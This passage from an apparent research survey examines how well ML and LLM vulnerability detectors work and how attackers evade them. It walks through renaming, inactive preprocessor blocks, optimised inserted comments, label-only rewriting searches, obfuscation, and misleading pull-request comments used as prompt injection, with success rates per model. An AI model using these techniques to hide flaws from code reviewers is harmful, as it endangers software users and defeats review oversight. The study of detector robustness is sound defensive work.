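| 0.12% | 2% |

The last row uses the proportion of vulnerable functions in Real-Vul, a test built from whole codebases. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) took ten C and C++ projects, including Linux and Chromium, and put earlier code in the training set and later code in the test set. The test set had 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" because some may contain unreported flaws.

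On its original data, LineVul had a precision of 96% and an F1 of 90%. On Real-Vul, its precision fell to 1% and its F1 to 2%, with 114,629 false alarms. Its recall there was 90%, but that figure is probably inflated, because Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, much of which LineVul had trained on. Low precision is hard to avoid on Real-Vul because so few of its functions are vulnerable. A false positive rate of just 1% would produce over 9,000 false alarms, against at most 1,110 correct ones.

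Retraining on realistic data did not solve the problem. LineVul and the graph-based detector DeepWukong reached 99% accuracy with 0% recall because they learned to classify everything as harmless. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, LineVul reached 99% recall and 11% precision. This result is hard to reconcile with the 51% AUC they report for the same model. AUC measures how often a model ranks a vulnerable function above a non-vulnerable one, and 51% is close to chance.

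*It Only Gets Worse* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced seven published detectors with their original code and data, then tested them on 27,418 vulnerable and 203,317 other functions from real software. SySeVR, an early neural detector, fell from a published F1 of 92% to 38%, and LineVul fell from 91% to 54%. PILOT fell only from 55% to 54%, and PDBERT from 59% to 56%. PDBERT had one of the lowest published scores but did best of the seven on this test.

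In another test, the detectors found between 10% and 55% of 20 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. The sample was small, and it contained no benign functions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Low precision wastes reviewers' time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The detector in the 1% example has three times that precision, but someone would still have to read 495 false alarms.

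### How newer models do

The paired test is still difficult for models newer than the fine-tuned ones of 2024. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 200 PrimeVul pairs to seven language models, asked about each function three times and took the majority answer. The models got 7% to 18% of the pairs right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9%, GPT-5.2 8% and Grok 4.3 18%.

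To interpret such numbers, Cichoń and Dmitruk compare them with a guesser that flags every function with the same probability *p*. The guesser labels both functions in a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses the labels equally often. The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs thus averages zero for any such guesser, and a positive difference means that the repair moved the verdict in the right direction. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and reversed 1.9%, a difference of 15.8 points. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 20.7% right but reversed 11.2%, a difference of 9.5 points. By this measure, GPT-4 in 2024 was about 5 points better than guessing.

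None of this shows in F1. If half of the functions are vulnerable, the guesser's precision is 50% and its recall is *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). This rises with *p* to a maximum of 67%, which CodeBERT without fine-tuning scored by flagging every function. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of the 1,000 pairs and had the best F1 of the seven models on five of six benchmarks. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order), but only weakly with the share of pairs that the model got right (0.16).

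Agents do somewhat better, though not by much when they judge one function at a time. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) ran two published agent systems on three open-weight models released that year. On PrimeVul's pairs, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the agents reached 52% to 59%. They got 13% to 26% of pairs right, with false positive rates of 20% to 76%. *MetaVul* (2026) searched automatically for better ways to organise an agent. With its best design, the older GPT-4o got 103 of 435 pairs right, compared with 81 for the next best method. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one much higher result, 64% of the same 435 pairs, from a group of agents that first writes down how the code is supposed to behave.

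The models may contain more information than their answers reveal. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of language models. When the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code were similar in length, the probe ranked the vulnerable one higher 78% of the time, while the models' own verdicts were at or slightly above chance. But when the repair had removed code, the probe was right only about 55% of the time, so it may mostly have learned to detect added checks. Lbath and Amini's own detector, which also uses a probe, reached 60% accuracy in about a second per function. The better agent system on the same model was about as accurate but took minutes.

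This is difficult partly because a function's own code often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, as with `save_score` and its callers. Zhang and Chen compare their results with an earlier manual audit that judged 104 functions to be truly vulnerable. The auditors thought that none of the 104 could be identified as vulnerable from the function's text alone. Even with the project's history, the known fix and about 20 minutes per function, Zhang and Chen's agent left 22% of cases undecided.

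We can therefore infer little from the low pair scores about agents that search a whole project and run its code. More capable models have also come out since these tests. But wider access doesn't guarantee useful reports. *Antaeus* (2026), a system that searches repositories for flaws in program logic, confirmed 20 vulnerabilities among 1,732 findings with Claude Opus 4.7, or one in 87. A simpler agent with the same model found only five, but they made up almost the same share of its findings. Penetration testers confirmed a far higher share of the findings from the early version of Anthropic's scanner.

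False alarms remain common when current models label single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15% to 46% for general-purpose models. The paper promotes its authors' own specialised model, so its comparison deserves some caution. Even a 15% rate would produce 1,485 false alarms in the project with 10,000 functions.

### The attacker picks the sample

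Suppose now that a detector's recall of 90% is accurate, with sound labels and a realistic mix of code. It is still an average. The 100 vulnerable functions might divide as follows, in an invented example:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable functions | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds memory access | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| SQL injection | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Missing authorisation check | 5 | 0 | 0% |
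| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Published recall is an average over the benchmark's flaws, but an attacker can choose the type of flaw the detector is worst at finding. If type *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the benchmark and the detector finds a share *rᵢ* of it, the published recall is the weighted average Σ*wᵢrᵢ*, while the attacker faces the smallest *rᵢ* among the types they are able to use. The detector catches nine out of ten flaws introduced at random, but an attacker who knows the table of recall for each type can leave out an authorisation check and get past the detector every time, without any evasion technique.

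Real detectors do vary this much. Wang and colleagues report that PILOT and PDBERT were more than 90% accurate on SQL injection, where outside text becomes part of a database command, and 0% accurate on missing authorisation. The zero may rest on few samples, but results were also uneven on Real-Vul, where the detectors' F1 was 26 points higher for information leaks and code injection than for flaws in handling file paths or predictable return values. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the models did poorly on high-severity flaws, which attackers presumably want most.

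Newer language models miss some flaws too. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested six models on known flaws in four WordPress plugins. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate, 63%, but no model ever found the flaw in one of the plugins. An attacker who could choose among the four flaws would use that one. Human and AI reviewers of pull requests also miss some types of flaw more than others, as the section on comments and descriptions discusses.

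Benchmark accuracy weights each kind of vulnerability by how often people happened to find and fix it. In Zhang and Chen's corrected dataset, the three largest categories are all memory errors and cover a third of the vulnerable functions. Linux and Chrome supply 37% of all functions. A detector can score well on this benchmark and still do badly on a web application whose main danger is a missing permission check.

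Even among flaws of the same type, a detector can catch one and miss another. Wang and colleagues show two buffer overflows that differ only in how the data reaches the flawed line, and a detector caught only one of them. To see what makes a flaw harder to find, they removed possible complications from 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions. Removing calls to functions defined elsewhere raised recall by three to eight points in six of the seven detectors. Such calls are common in real programs, so they wouldn't make code look suspicious.

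The attacker's choice of flaw is limited. A library that doesn't use a database can't have an SQL injection flaw, and the flaw has to fit a feature that the project wants. The attacker also has to learn where the detector is weak, from published results or private trials. Even so, the defender can't assume that the attacker will choose a flaw at random.

*RealVuln* (2026) responds to this imbalance by recommending F3, a version of F1 that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, because a defender must find every flaw while an attacker needs only one that was missed. It argues that a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% rate. In the project with 10,000 functions, though, the first tool would raise 2,970 false alarms, and it protects the code only if someone reads them. F3 also makes indiscriminate flagging look better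 than F1 does. On a balanced benchmark, a detector that flags everything has an F3 of 91%. Like F1, F3 is an average, so it can't show whether a detector misses every flaw of a particular type.

### Measuring what an attack changes

If the detector catches the chosen flaw, the attacker has to evade detection. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable samples and TP the set of those samples that the detector flags before any attack. For an attack *A*, Flip(*A*) is the subset of TP that the detector labels benign after the attack, and Resist(*A*) is the subset it still flags. The definitions below follow Sun and colleagues.

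| Measure | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | \|Flip(*A*)\| / \|TP\| | share of correctly flagged vulnerabilities that the attack hides |
| Complete resistance | \|Resist(*A*₁) ∩ … ∩ Resist(*Aₖ*)\| / \|TP\| | share of them that stay flagged under every attack tested |
| Drop in recall | \|Flip(*A*)\| / *N* | share of all vulnerable samples that the attack newly hides |

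In the running example, *N* is 100 and the detector flags 90. An attack with an 80% success rate hides 72 of those, leaving 18 flagged. Recall drops from 90% to 18% and precision from 15% to 3.5%, while the published score, clean recall, stays at 90%. The 80% is invented, but Sun and colleagues measured higher combined success rates for five of their six models.

This calculation assumes that an attacker planted all 100 flaws. More often, 99 would be honest mistakes and one would be deliberate. If the attacker hides that one flaw, which the detector would otherwise have caught, recall falls from 90% to 89%. A team that monitors average recall would hardly notice the drop, although the attack succeeded completely.

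Complete resistance can be much lower than the results of any single attack would suggest. Suppose one attack hides 40 of the 90 flagged flaws (44%) and another hides 50 (56%). If 18 flaws are hidden by both, the two attacks together hide 72. The other 18 stay flagged under both attacks, so complete resistance is 18/90, or 20%. With no overlap it would be zero, and with the greatest possible overlap 44%, so the two success rates alone aren't enough to calculate it. Complete resistance also depends on which attacks are tested. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so a high figure may only mean that the researchers tried few attacks.

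Both Sun and colleagues and *ALIBI* (2026), a study of misleading comments, attack only the samples that the detector flagged beforehand, because including flaws it had missed would distort the attack success rate. Suppose a detector with 20% recall flags 20 of 100 vulnerable samples, and an attack hides 16 of those 20. The attack success rate is 80%. Dividing by all 100 samples gives 16%, which makes the detector look robust because it caught few flaws to begin with. Counting every benign verdict after the attack gives 96%, which includes the 80 flaws that the detector had already missed.

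Combining benign and vulnerable samples in one success rate can also obscure the difference between false alarms and missed flaws. *HogVul* (2026) points out that many evaluations report results this way. If a detector initially labels 90 vulnerable and 90 benign samples correctly, an attack that lets vulnerable code through by hiding 72 flaws has a success rate of 40%. An attack that causes 72 false alarms but hides no flaws has the same rate.

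Testing only the samples a detector flags gives each detector a different test set. A weak detector may catch only the most obvious flaws, which could also be the hardest to hide. Its attack success rate might then be lower than a better detector's, even if the better one would catch more flaws under attack. Papers therefore need to report clean recall alongside the attack success rate.

The false positive rate has to appear there too, because a detector that flags every function has a recall of 100%, an attack success rate of 0% and complete resistance of 100%. No edit can change its output, which doesn't depend on the code, but it would raise 9,900 false alarms in the example.

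Less extreme detectors can appear robust in the same way. Suppose an attacker's edits lower a vulnerable function's score from 0.7 to 0.4. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the flaw, while the same model with a threshold of 0.2 still flags it, along with every benign function that scores above 0.2. Because only the threshold differs, setting both detectors to the same false positive rate on benign code, as PrimeVul's score does, would remove the second one's advantage.

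## Can rewriting the code hide a vulnerability?

Rewriting code without changing its behaviour can often hide a flaw that a detector would otherwise have caught. In published experiments, such rewrites hid from 2% to nearly 100% of the flaws that detectors had caught. Much of this spread comes from differences in how much the attacker could see of the detector and how well the detector worked before the attack.

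### Why a harmless edit changes the verdict

The simplest change is to rename things. Here is `save_score` again, followed by a renamed copy:

```c
void save_score(int scores[10], int i, int value) {
    scores[i] = value;
}

void set_cell(int cells[10], int k, int v) {
    cells[k] = v;
}
```

A compiler turns both functions into the same instructions, and both write outside the array if the index is 12. But a language model receives different tokens for each, and a graph-based detector such as Devign receives the same edges with different text in the nodes. If a detector's output depended only on what the code does, it would give both functions the same label, but training a detector doesn't guarantee this.

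During training, a detector learns to rely on any feature that correlates with the label "vulnerable" in the training data. These features include a missing range check, but also common C buffer names, the length of a function, and the coding style of a project with many reported flaws. An attacker can change most of these without altering the flaw.

Suppose a simplified detector adds up evidence and flags a function if the total is above zero. The unchecked write contributes +2 and the names contribute +1. Changing the names could reduce their contribution to 0, and adding a comment like those in benign code could contribute −3. The total would then be −1, so the detector would label the function benign, even though the unchecked write still contributes +2.

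Real models react to text that has no effect on the program. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor lines (instructions that C handles before compiling) from 5,000 vulnerable functions that nobody had altered to fool a detector. The number of flaws detected rose from 1,552 to 1,685 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and from 1,121 to 1,179 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model for code.

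### Families of change

Researchers have tried many edits, which fall into four rough families:

| Family | Example | What changes for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `scores` becomes `cells` | The tokens, but not the structure |
| Text or code that never runs | A comment, an unused definition, a branch whose condition is always false | More tokens; a branch also adds to the graph |
| Restructured control flow | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop; a condition is negated and its two branches swapped | The order of tokens and the shape of the graph |
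| Obfuscation | Calculations replace constants; a small custom interpreter runs the program | Almost everything |

The last family, obfuscation, overlaps with the others because the term can mean anything that makes code harder to understand. This section treats comments only as extra tokens. The next section covers comments that carry an argument or an instruction to the model, which work differently.

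To hide a vulnerability, an edit has to change something the detector uses. *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared its restructuring edits with three earlier attacks that replace names. Renaming changed the average number of connections per node in a program's graph by at most 0.004%, while restructuring raised it by about 11%. Renaming is therefore a poor way to attack a detector that relies mainly on the graph's shape.

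### Attacks that use the model's weights

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to choose edits. For each token in an inserted string, the gradients indicate which replacements would probably make the answer "benign" more likely. The attacker tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process.

Sun and colleagues adapted this method to source code in a study that first appeared in February 2026 as *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. The study was later retitled to describe the edits only as preserving syntax and compilation, which is closer to what the experiments checked. It uses 5,000 C and C++ functions labeled "vulnerable", with 3,000 from PrimeVul, 1,000 from BigVul and 1,000 from DiverseVul. The five kinds of edits are renaming, comments, inactive preprocessor blocks, unused macro definitions, and branches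 that never run.

The attack doesn't tailor a string to each function. It looks for one string σ that works on average across ten functions *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, by maximising

J(σ) = (1/10) Σⱼ [log p(benign | T(*xⱼ*, σ)) − log p(vulnerable | T(*xⱼ*, σ))]

where T(*xⱼ*, σ) is the function with the string inserted, and p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive J means that the model prefers "benign" on average. The string then goes unchanged into every other function, so the attacker pays for the search only once.

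CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 of the 5,000 functions before the attack. Only 4 of them stayed flagged under all five kinds of edit. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 2 of 1,552 functions (0.13%) stayed flagged. StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter code model, did better, with 9.6% staying flagged.

### Preparing the attack on another model

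Most attackers can't see a commercial model's weights, but they can run the search on a surrogate model and use the resulting string against the target. This works to the extent that both models have learned similar associations, which is plausible because developers train them on much of the same public code.

Sun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the surrogate. The table gives the share of each target's correct detections that each kind of edit turned into a benign verdict:

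| Target | Renaming | Comment | Inactive block | Unused macro | Branch that never runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27% | 92% | 99% | 86% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 65% | 99% | 96% | 60% |
| CodeAstra | 5% | 79% | 43% | 75% | 72% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 87% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 65% | 72% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 18% | 28% | 22% | 18% |

At least one of the five edits flipped 87% of GPT-4o's correct detections and 44% of GPT-5-mini's. Recall fell from 46% to about 6% for GPT-4o and from 74% to about 41% for GPT-5-mini.

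These combined rates, 87% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-5-mini, assume that the attacker knows which edit works on which function, which requires trying the edits on the target and seeing its verdicts. An attacker who uses a single kind of edit and never sees a verdict would hide at most 72% of GPT-4o's detections and 28% of GPT-5-mini's. The combined rates don't measure the effect of putting several edits into one function, which might work better or worse.

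The success of renaming depends heavily on the surrogate. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, names prepared on two very small models of the same family hid 6% to 7% of detections, names prepared on the 14-billion-parameter model hid 27%, and names prepared on the target itself hid 93%. Withholding the weights would therefore have protected this model fairly well against renaming, but would have done almost nothing against inactive blocks. Blocks prepared on a surrogate hid 99% of detections, although that surrogate was a smaller model of the same family.

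GPT-5-mini has no such sibling with public weights. When Sun and colleagues used the larger Qwen model to prepare new names, the success rate against GPT-5-mini rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They take this as a sign that GPT-5-mini's resistance wasn't due to the weak surrogate. That may be right, but both surrogates come from the same family and may both be too different from GPT-5-mini to reveal its weaknesses.

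Inserted text is dangerous because a search optimises it. Random tokens in a comment flipped 13.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections, while an optimised string of the same length flipped 91.5%. Searching for new names helped much less without the target's weights. Random new names flipped 7% to 30% of detections, depending on the model, about the same range as the transferred names in the table.

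White-box access doesn't always give the strongest attack. Comments prepared directly on Llama 3.1 8B hid 42% of its detections, while comments prepared on the surrogate hid 65%. For CodeAstra, direct preparation raised the success rate of renaming from 5% to 85% but lowered that of inactive blocks from 43% to 17%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the search sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution. A detector may therefore withstand a direct attack only because the search failed.

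### Searching with scores or labels

An attacker without a surrogate can learn from the target's own answers, most easily if each one comes with a confidence score.

*HogVul* (January 2026) uses these scores to combine renaming with restructured loops and conditions. It keeps twenty candidate versions of a function and measures how far each lowers the model's confidence in the right label. It then runs up to twenty rounds of particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best in the group. When one kind of edit stops helping, the search switches to the other and keeps the progress already made.

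*HogVul* attacks CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, three small models from 2020 and 2021. Across three datasets, the attack changed 75% to 97% of correct verdicts, compared with 45% to 82% for an earlier renaming attack and 49% to 75% for one that inserts dead code. These rates count both missed flaws and false alarms on benign code, so they don't measure evasion alone. The relevant test for evasion was a separate one on vulnerable samples only, and in it *HogVul* raised the share of missed flaws in every setting.

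The attackers in Rath and colleagues' study (October 2025) see only the detector's labels. Their program generates every variant of a function that its rules allow, without any search. The rules include splitting an assignment into steps, negating a condition, and exchanging `for` and `while`, and the program also combines rules in pairs. The attack succeeds if the detector labels any variant benign.

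| Detector | Type | Dataset | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Graph neural network | Devign | 53% |
| ReGVD | Graph neural network with a code transformer | Devign | 36% |
| Devign | Graph neural network | Devign | 33% |
| UniXcoder | Transformer trained partly on syntax trees | BigVul | 13% |
| LineVul | Transformer trained on text | BigVul | 2% |

Rath and colleagues conclude that graph-based detectors are more fragile under restructuring. This makes sense because the edits change the graph, but the two transformers in the last rows also used a different dataset. LineVul's detections on BigVul may be unusually stable because so many of the test functions have copies in the training data.

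The share of all detections that the attack hid may well be lower than 53%. For ReVeal, the listed success rate is 49% for negating a condition but only 39% for all single edits together. If both were shares of the same functions, the combined rate would be at least 49%, because it would include every success from negating a condition. The rates must therefore have different denominators, and the edits could be applied to at most 63% of a detector's correct detections.

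A guided search can do much better with the same access. In *Shield broken*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SVulAttack, which also has access only to labels. To partly make up for the missing score, it uses similarity between pieces of code to estimate which statements matter most and how confident the model is. A greedy or genetic search then chooses which edits to combine. Against LineVul it reached 49.0%, about two and a half times the rate of the dead-code attack that *HogVul* also used for comparison. LineVul's 2% in the other study therefore probably reflects a weak attack more than a strong detector, although the edits and samples may also have differed. Jiang and colleagues also attacked newer models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.

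A language model can also do the rewriting. EaTVul, an evasion attack from 2024, relied on ChatGPT. In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model an example and one of 19 rules at a time, and ask it to rewrite a function without changing its behavior. If the detector still flags the result, the program tries another rule, up to a set limit. The attack evaded up to 81.5% of detections on BigVul and 60.3% on Devign, while four earlier methods typically stayed below 40%. Without the rules, the model's rewrites were 15 to 30 points less effective. Changing control statements and adding layers of nesting worked best.

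Jung and colleagues found GraphCodeBERT more robust than the other five detectors. However, it caught only 40% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul, where three of the others caught over 94%, so the flaws it caught may have been the most obvious ones. On Devign it had the highest recall of the six, 83%, but a precision of just 55%. It is also harder for a rewrite to push a function's score below the threshold when a detector flags code so readily.

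The studies differ too much for a ranking, but the level of access and the age of the victims are easy to compare:

| Study | What the attacker sees | Reported success | Newest model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Weights, or only a surrogate's weights | Over 99% on CodeAstra with weights; 44% on GPT-5-mini by transfer | GPT-5-mini (2025) |
| *HogVul* | Scores | 75% to 97%, including false alarms | CodeT5 (2021) |
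| Rath and colleagues | Labels | 2% to 53% | UniXcoder and others (2022) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Labels | 49% on LineVul | GPT-5 nano (2025) |
| Jung and colleagues | Labels | Up to 81.5% | StarCoder2 3B (2024) |

### How good were the detections that disappeared?

Hiding a flaw from a detector matters only if the detector could find flaws in the first place. In Sun and colleagues' study, StarCoder2 flagged about 99% of the 5,000 functions before any attack. All of those functions were vulnerable, and the study gives false positive rates only for the other five models, so we can't tell whether StarCoder2 was detecting flaws or would flag nearly any code.

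Four of the five transferred edits flipped at most 4% of StarCoder2's detections, which would fit a model that flags nearly all code, vulnerable or not. But the fifth, an unused macro, flipped 87%. The evidence doesn't settle whether StarCoder2 was a good detector with one weakness or a poor one that flagged most code by default.

For the other models, Sun and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 benign functions:

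| Model | Clean recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 19.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 14.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 11.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 9.8 points |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | −0.9 points |

A detector that guesses has equal recall and false positive rate, so the difference between them is zero. CodeAstra was therefore no better than guessing on these samples. The fall from 3,454 detections to 4 shows that an attacker can almost always get this model to answer "benign", but not that the same attack would hide flaws from a detector that works.

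GPT-5-mini was the best at separating vulnerable functions from benign ones and the most resistant to the edits. Some of that resistance may come from a low threshold for flagging code, since it flagged more than half of the benign functions. But a low threshold can't fully explain it, because CodeAstra flagged even more benign functions and was far less resistant.

Sun and colleagues also applied the attacks to the benign functions that each model had correctly passed. All of them stayed benign, which they take as evidence that the edits target vulnerable code and don't just scramble the labels. The test does rule out scrambling, but an edit that made a model label everything benign would pass it too. A better test would apply the edits to false alarms, the benign functions that a model had wrongly flagged. If those turned benign at the same rate as the vulnerable functions, the edits would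 be making the model less likely to flag code in general, reducing both true and false alarms.

Wrong labels can also inflate the count of successful attacks. If a function labelled vulnerable never was, a verdict that flips to "benign" is now correct but still counts as a success. BigVul and Devign both contain many functions wrongly labelled vulnerable. A fifth of Sun and colleagues' functions come from BigVul, and Rath and colleagues tested the three graph neural networks on Devign. A flipped verdict still proves that the detector was inconsistent, since the program's behaviour hadn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the detector missed a real vulnerability.

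### When rewriting exposes a flaw

Not every edit helps the attacker. Li and colleagues (December 2025) applied 19 obfuscation techniques to 565 vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for programs on blockchains), C, C++ and Python, and gave the results to 15 language models. They counted a flaw as found only if the model named its type correctly. Some flaws disappeared after obfuscation, and others appeared for the first time:

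| Dataset | Cases where the model lost the flaw | Cases where the model newly found it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-bugs (Solidity) | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| ReposVul (C++) | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| PrimeVul (C) | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| ReposVul (Python) | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The losses and gains nearly cancel out, but both are shares of all cases, including the many flaws that the models had missed anyway. They therefore understate how often obfuscation hides a flaw that a model had found. On the original PrimeVul files, the 15 models found the right flaw only about 15% of the time on average, so losing it in 8.4% of all cases means losing more than half of the correct detections (8.4/14.6 ≈ 57%). The gains of 7.1% amount to about 8% of the flaws previously missed. On Smart-bugs, where the models started at 58%, they lost about 18% of their correct detections and found about 19% of what they had missed.

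Gains in detection matter most to an attacker who can't test the edited code, because an edit may expose a flaw that the detector would have missed. An attacker who can test it will discard any version that is easier to detect, so only the losses in detection matter.

Li and colleagues suggest that some edits help the models by removing misleading surface cues. For instance, deleting comments raised the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's success on PrimeVul from 29% to 35%. Llama and Qwen also made extra detections in the other study once the comments were gone. Some of the changes may be noise from models that are close to guessing.

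Obfuscation also made the models more likely to issue warnings. If any warning counts as a detection, whatever type of flaw it names, obfuscation rarely lowered the detection rate and often raised it. Renaming variables raised the share of PrimeVul files in which Qwen2.5-14B reported some flaw from 39% to 80%. This would have hurt the attacker at a merge gate that blocks every change with a warning. But if a person checks the warning and dismisses it because the flaw it describes isn't there, the real flaw may still get through.

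Two techniques greatly reduced detection. Virtualisation, which replaces a program with instructions for a custom interpreter, hid about 80% of detected flaws in C and C++, and mixing in a second programming language hid about 75%. However, GPT-4o wrote all the obfuscated versions, and the PrimeVul files average 256 lines. A model that rewrites a whole file as an interpreter can easily remove the flaw by accident, in which case the detector would be right not to report it.

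The study also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex, on the 40 files where obfuscation had most harmed or helped the other models. The agents usually found more flaws than the models on their own, with or without obfuscation. Obfuscation seldom made them miss a flaw they otherwise found, except when it used virtualisation or inline assembly (low-level processor instructions inside the program). Li and colleagues call the agents substantially more robust in one place, but elsewhere describe the effect of obfuscation as almost identical to that on ordinary models. The files were few and chosen for their extreme results, so they are weak evidence for either statement.

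### Would these edits work in a real project?

Code that doesn't compile is useless to an attacker. Sun and colleagues tried to compile 1,434 edited functions and counted failures against the attacker. All of them compiled except 131 of the renamed ones, where the new names clashed with names in standard libraries. Rath and colleagues report that every edited file from the Devign dataset compiled, and Jung and colleagues report a rate of 97%. *HogVul* measures how similar the edited code is to the original, which doesn't show whether the edited code compiles.

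Showing that the flaw is still there and still exploitable is harder. Comments and inactive preprocessor code can't affect it because the C compiler discards them, and a branch that never runs can't change the program's behaviour. Restructuring the code is riskier. Rath and colleagues compared 100 edited files with the originals by hand and judged them all equivalent. Jung and colleagues ran unit tests, which 92% of the rewritten programs passed. The tests detected changed behaviour in the other 8%. Passing doesn't prove that the flaw remains, because ordinary tests often don't trigger it.

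One of the 19 rules in *AdvCodeGen* can repair a flaw instead of hiding it. The rule multiplies some values by 2.0 and then by 0.5, which appears to leave a comparison such as `x + y > z` unchanged, but in C it also converts integers to floating-point numbers. Suppose that in the original code `x + y` can grow too large for an integer and wrap round to a negative number, so that a size check passes when it should fail. The rewritten sum doesn't wrap, so the check works and a benign verdict would be correct. Running an exploit before and after the edit would catch such cases.

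A human reader might stop many of these attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised strings often look unnatural, and that tools enforcing a project's naming rules might flag them. The success rates they report are for a setting with no such check. A maintainer would also question code that multiplies a number by 2 and then by a half, and would be unlikely to accept a small feature that came with its own interpreter.

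Restructured code looks less suspicious. Rath and colleagues showed examples of their edits to ten people with programming experience, and all ten found them natural, though four said they wouldn't write some of them themselves. But the participants saw short examples of each rule, while the attack on average doubled the number of lines in a function. A reviewer may well notice that many edits in one function, even if a single split condition barely stands out.

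All these attacks take little computation. A transfer attack needs only one query to the target once the string exists, and the same string works on many functions. *HogVul* used about 69 queries per function (30,000 queries for 436 functions), but it needs scores, which a language-model reviewer often doesn't give. Rath and colleagues produced 28,828 variants of 178 functions that UniXcoder had flagged in about six minutes. That is about 160 variants per function, and the attacker needs a verdict on each one until an attempt succeeds. This is feasible on a private copy of a project's review process but would be wildly impractical in public pull requests.

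The main limitation of these results is the age of the models attacked. *HogVul* and Rath and colleagues attacked classifiers from 2022 or earlier, which few teams would now choose for a new merge gate. The newest models in any of the six studies came out in 2025, and most of the experiments gave the model one function or file without the rest of the project. An agent that can run the program can observe an out-of-bounds write regardless of variable names, if it runs the right test. GPT-5-mini's lower rate suggests that newer models may resist these edits better, but that is only one model, and the attacker in that experiment didn't adapt to its answers.

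## Can comments and descriptions change the verdict?

An attacker can also leave the code alone and write misleading comments or descriptions of it. These can change a language model's verdict, but published results range from no measurable effect to approval of 32 out of 33 known flaws. The most successful attackers wrote their text for one particular code change and revised it after each rejection.

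### Why a language model reads the comments

A language model receives comments and descriptions as text alongside the code, although a compiler ignores them. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how two review tools build their prompts. PR-Agent puts a pull request's title, branch name and description in the same message as the changed lines. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, includes the title, description and commit messages in its prompt.

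Relying on comments is sensible when authors are honest. For `save_score`, a comment saying that every caller checks `i` would be useful evidence, since the function doesn't show it. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a flaw at 50%, and reassuring comments are ten times as common on safe code as on vulnerable code. Such a comment should lower the estimate to 1/11, or about 9%. But an attacker would write the same comment above vulnerable code. If the author may be hostile, the comment is very weak evidence, and the estimate should stay near 50% until the reviewer has looked at the callers.

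Misleading text works through its meaning, unlike the optimised strings in the previous section, which make no sense to a human reader. It may claim that someone has already approved the code, that a tool found nothing, or that another part of the program removes the danger. It may also contain orders to the model, a technique called prompt injection. Thornton used comments that combined false claims with requests not to report the flaw, but left out blatant commands because a human reader would notice them.

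### Fixed comments had no clear effect

Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long. Each came in several versions with identical code and different comments: none, accurate, neutral, subtly wrong, or openly designed to suppress a warning. Eight models reviewed them, for a total of 9,366 evaluations. The main comparison was between code with no comments and the same code with comments designed to suppress a warning:

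| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, misleading comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
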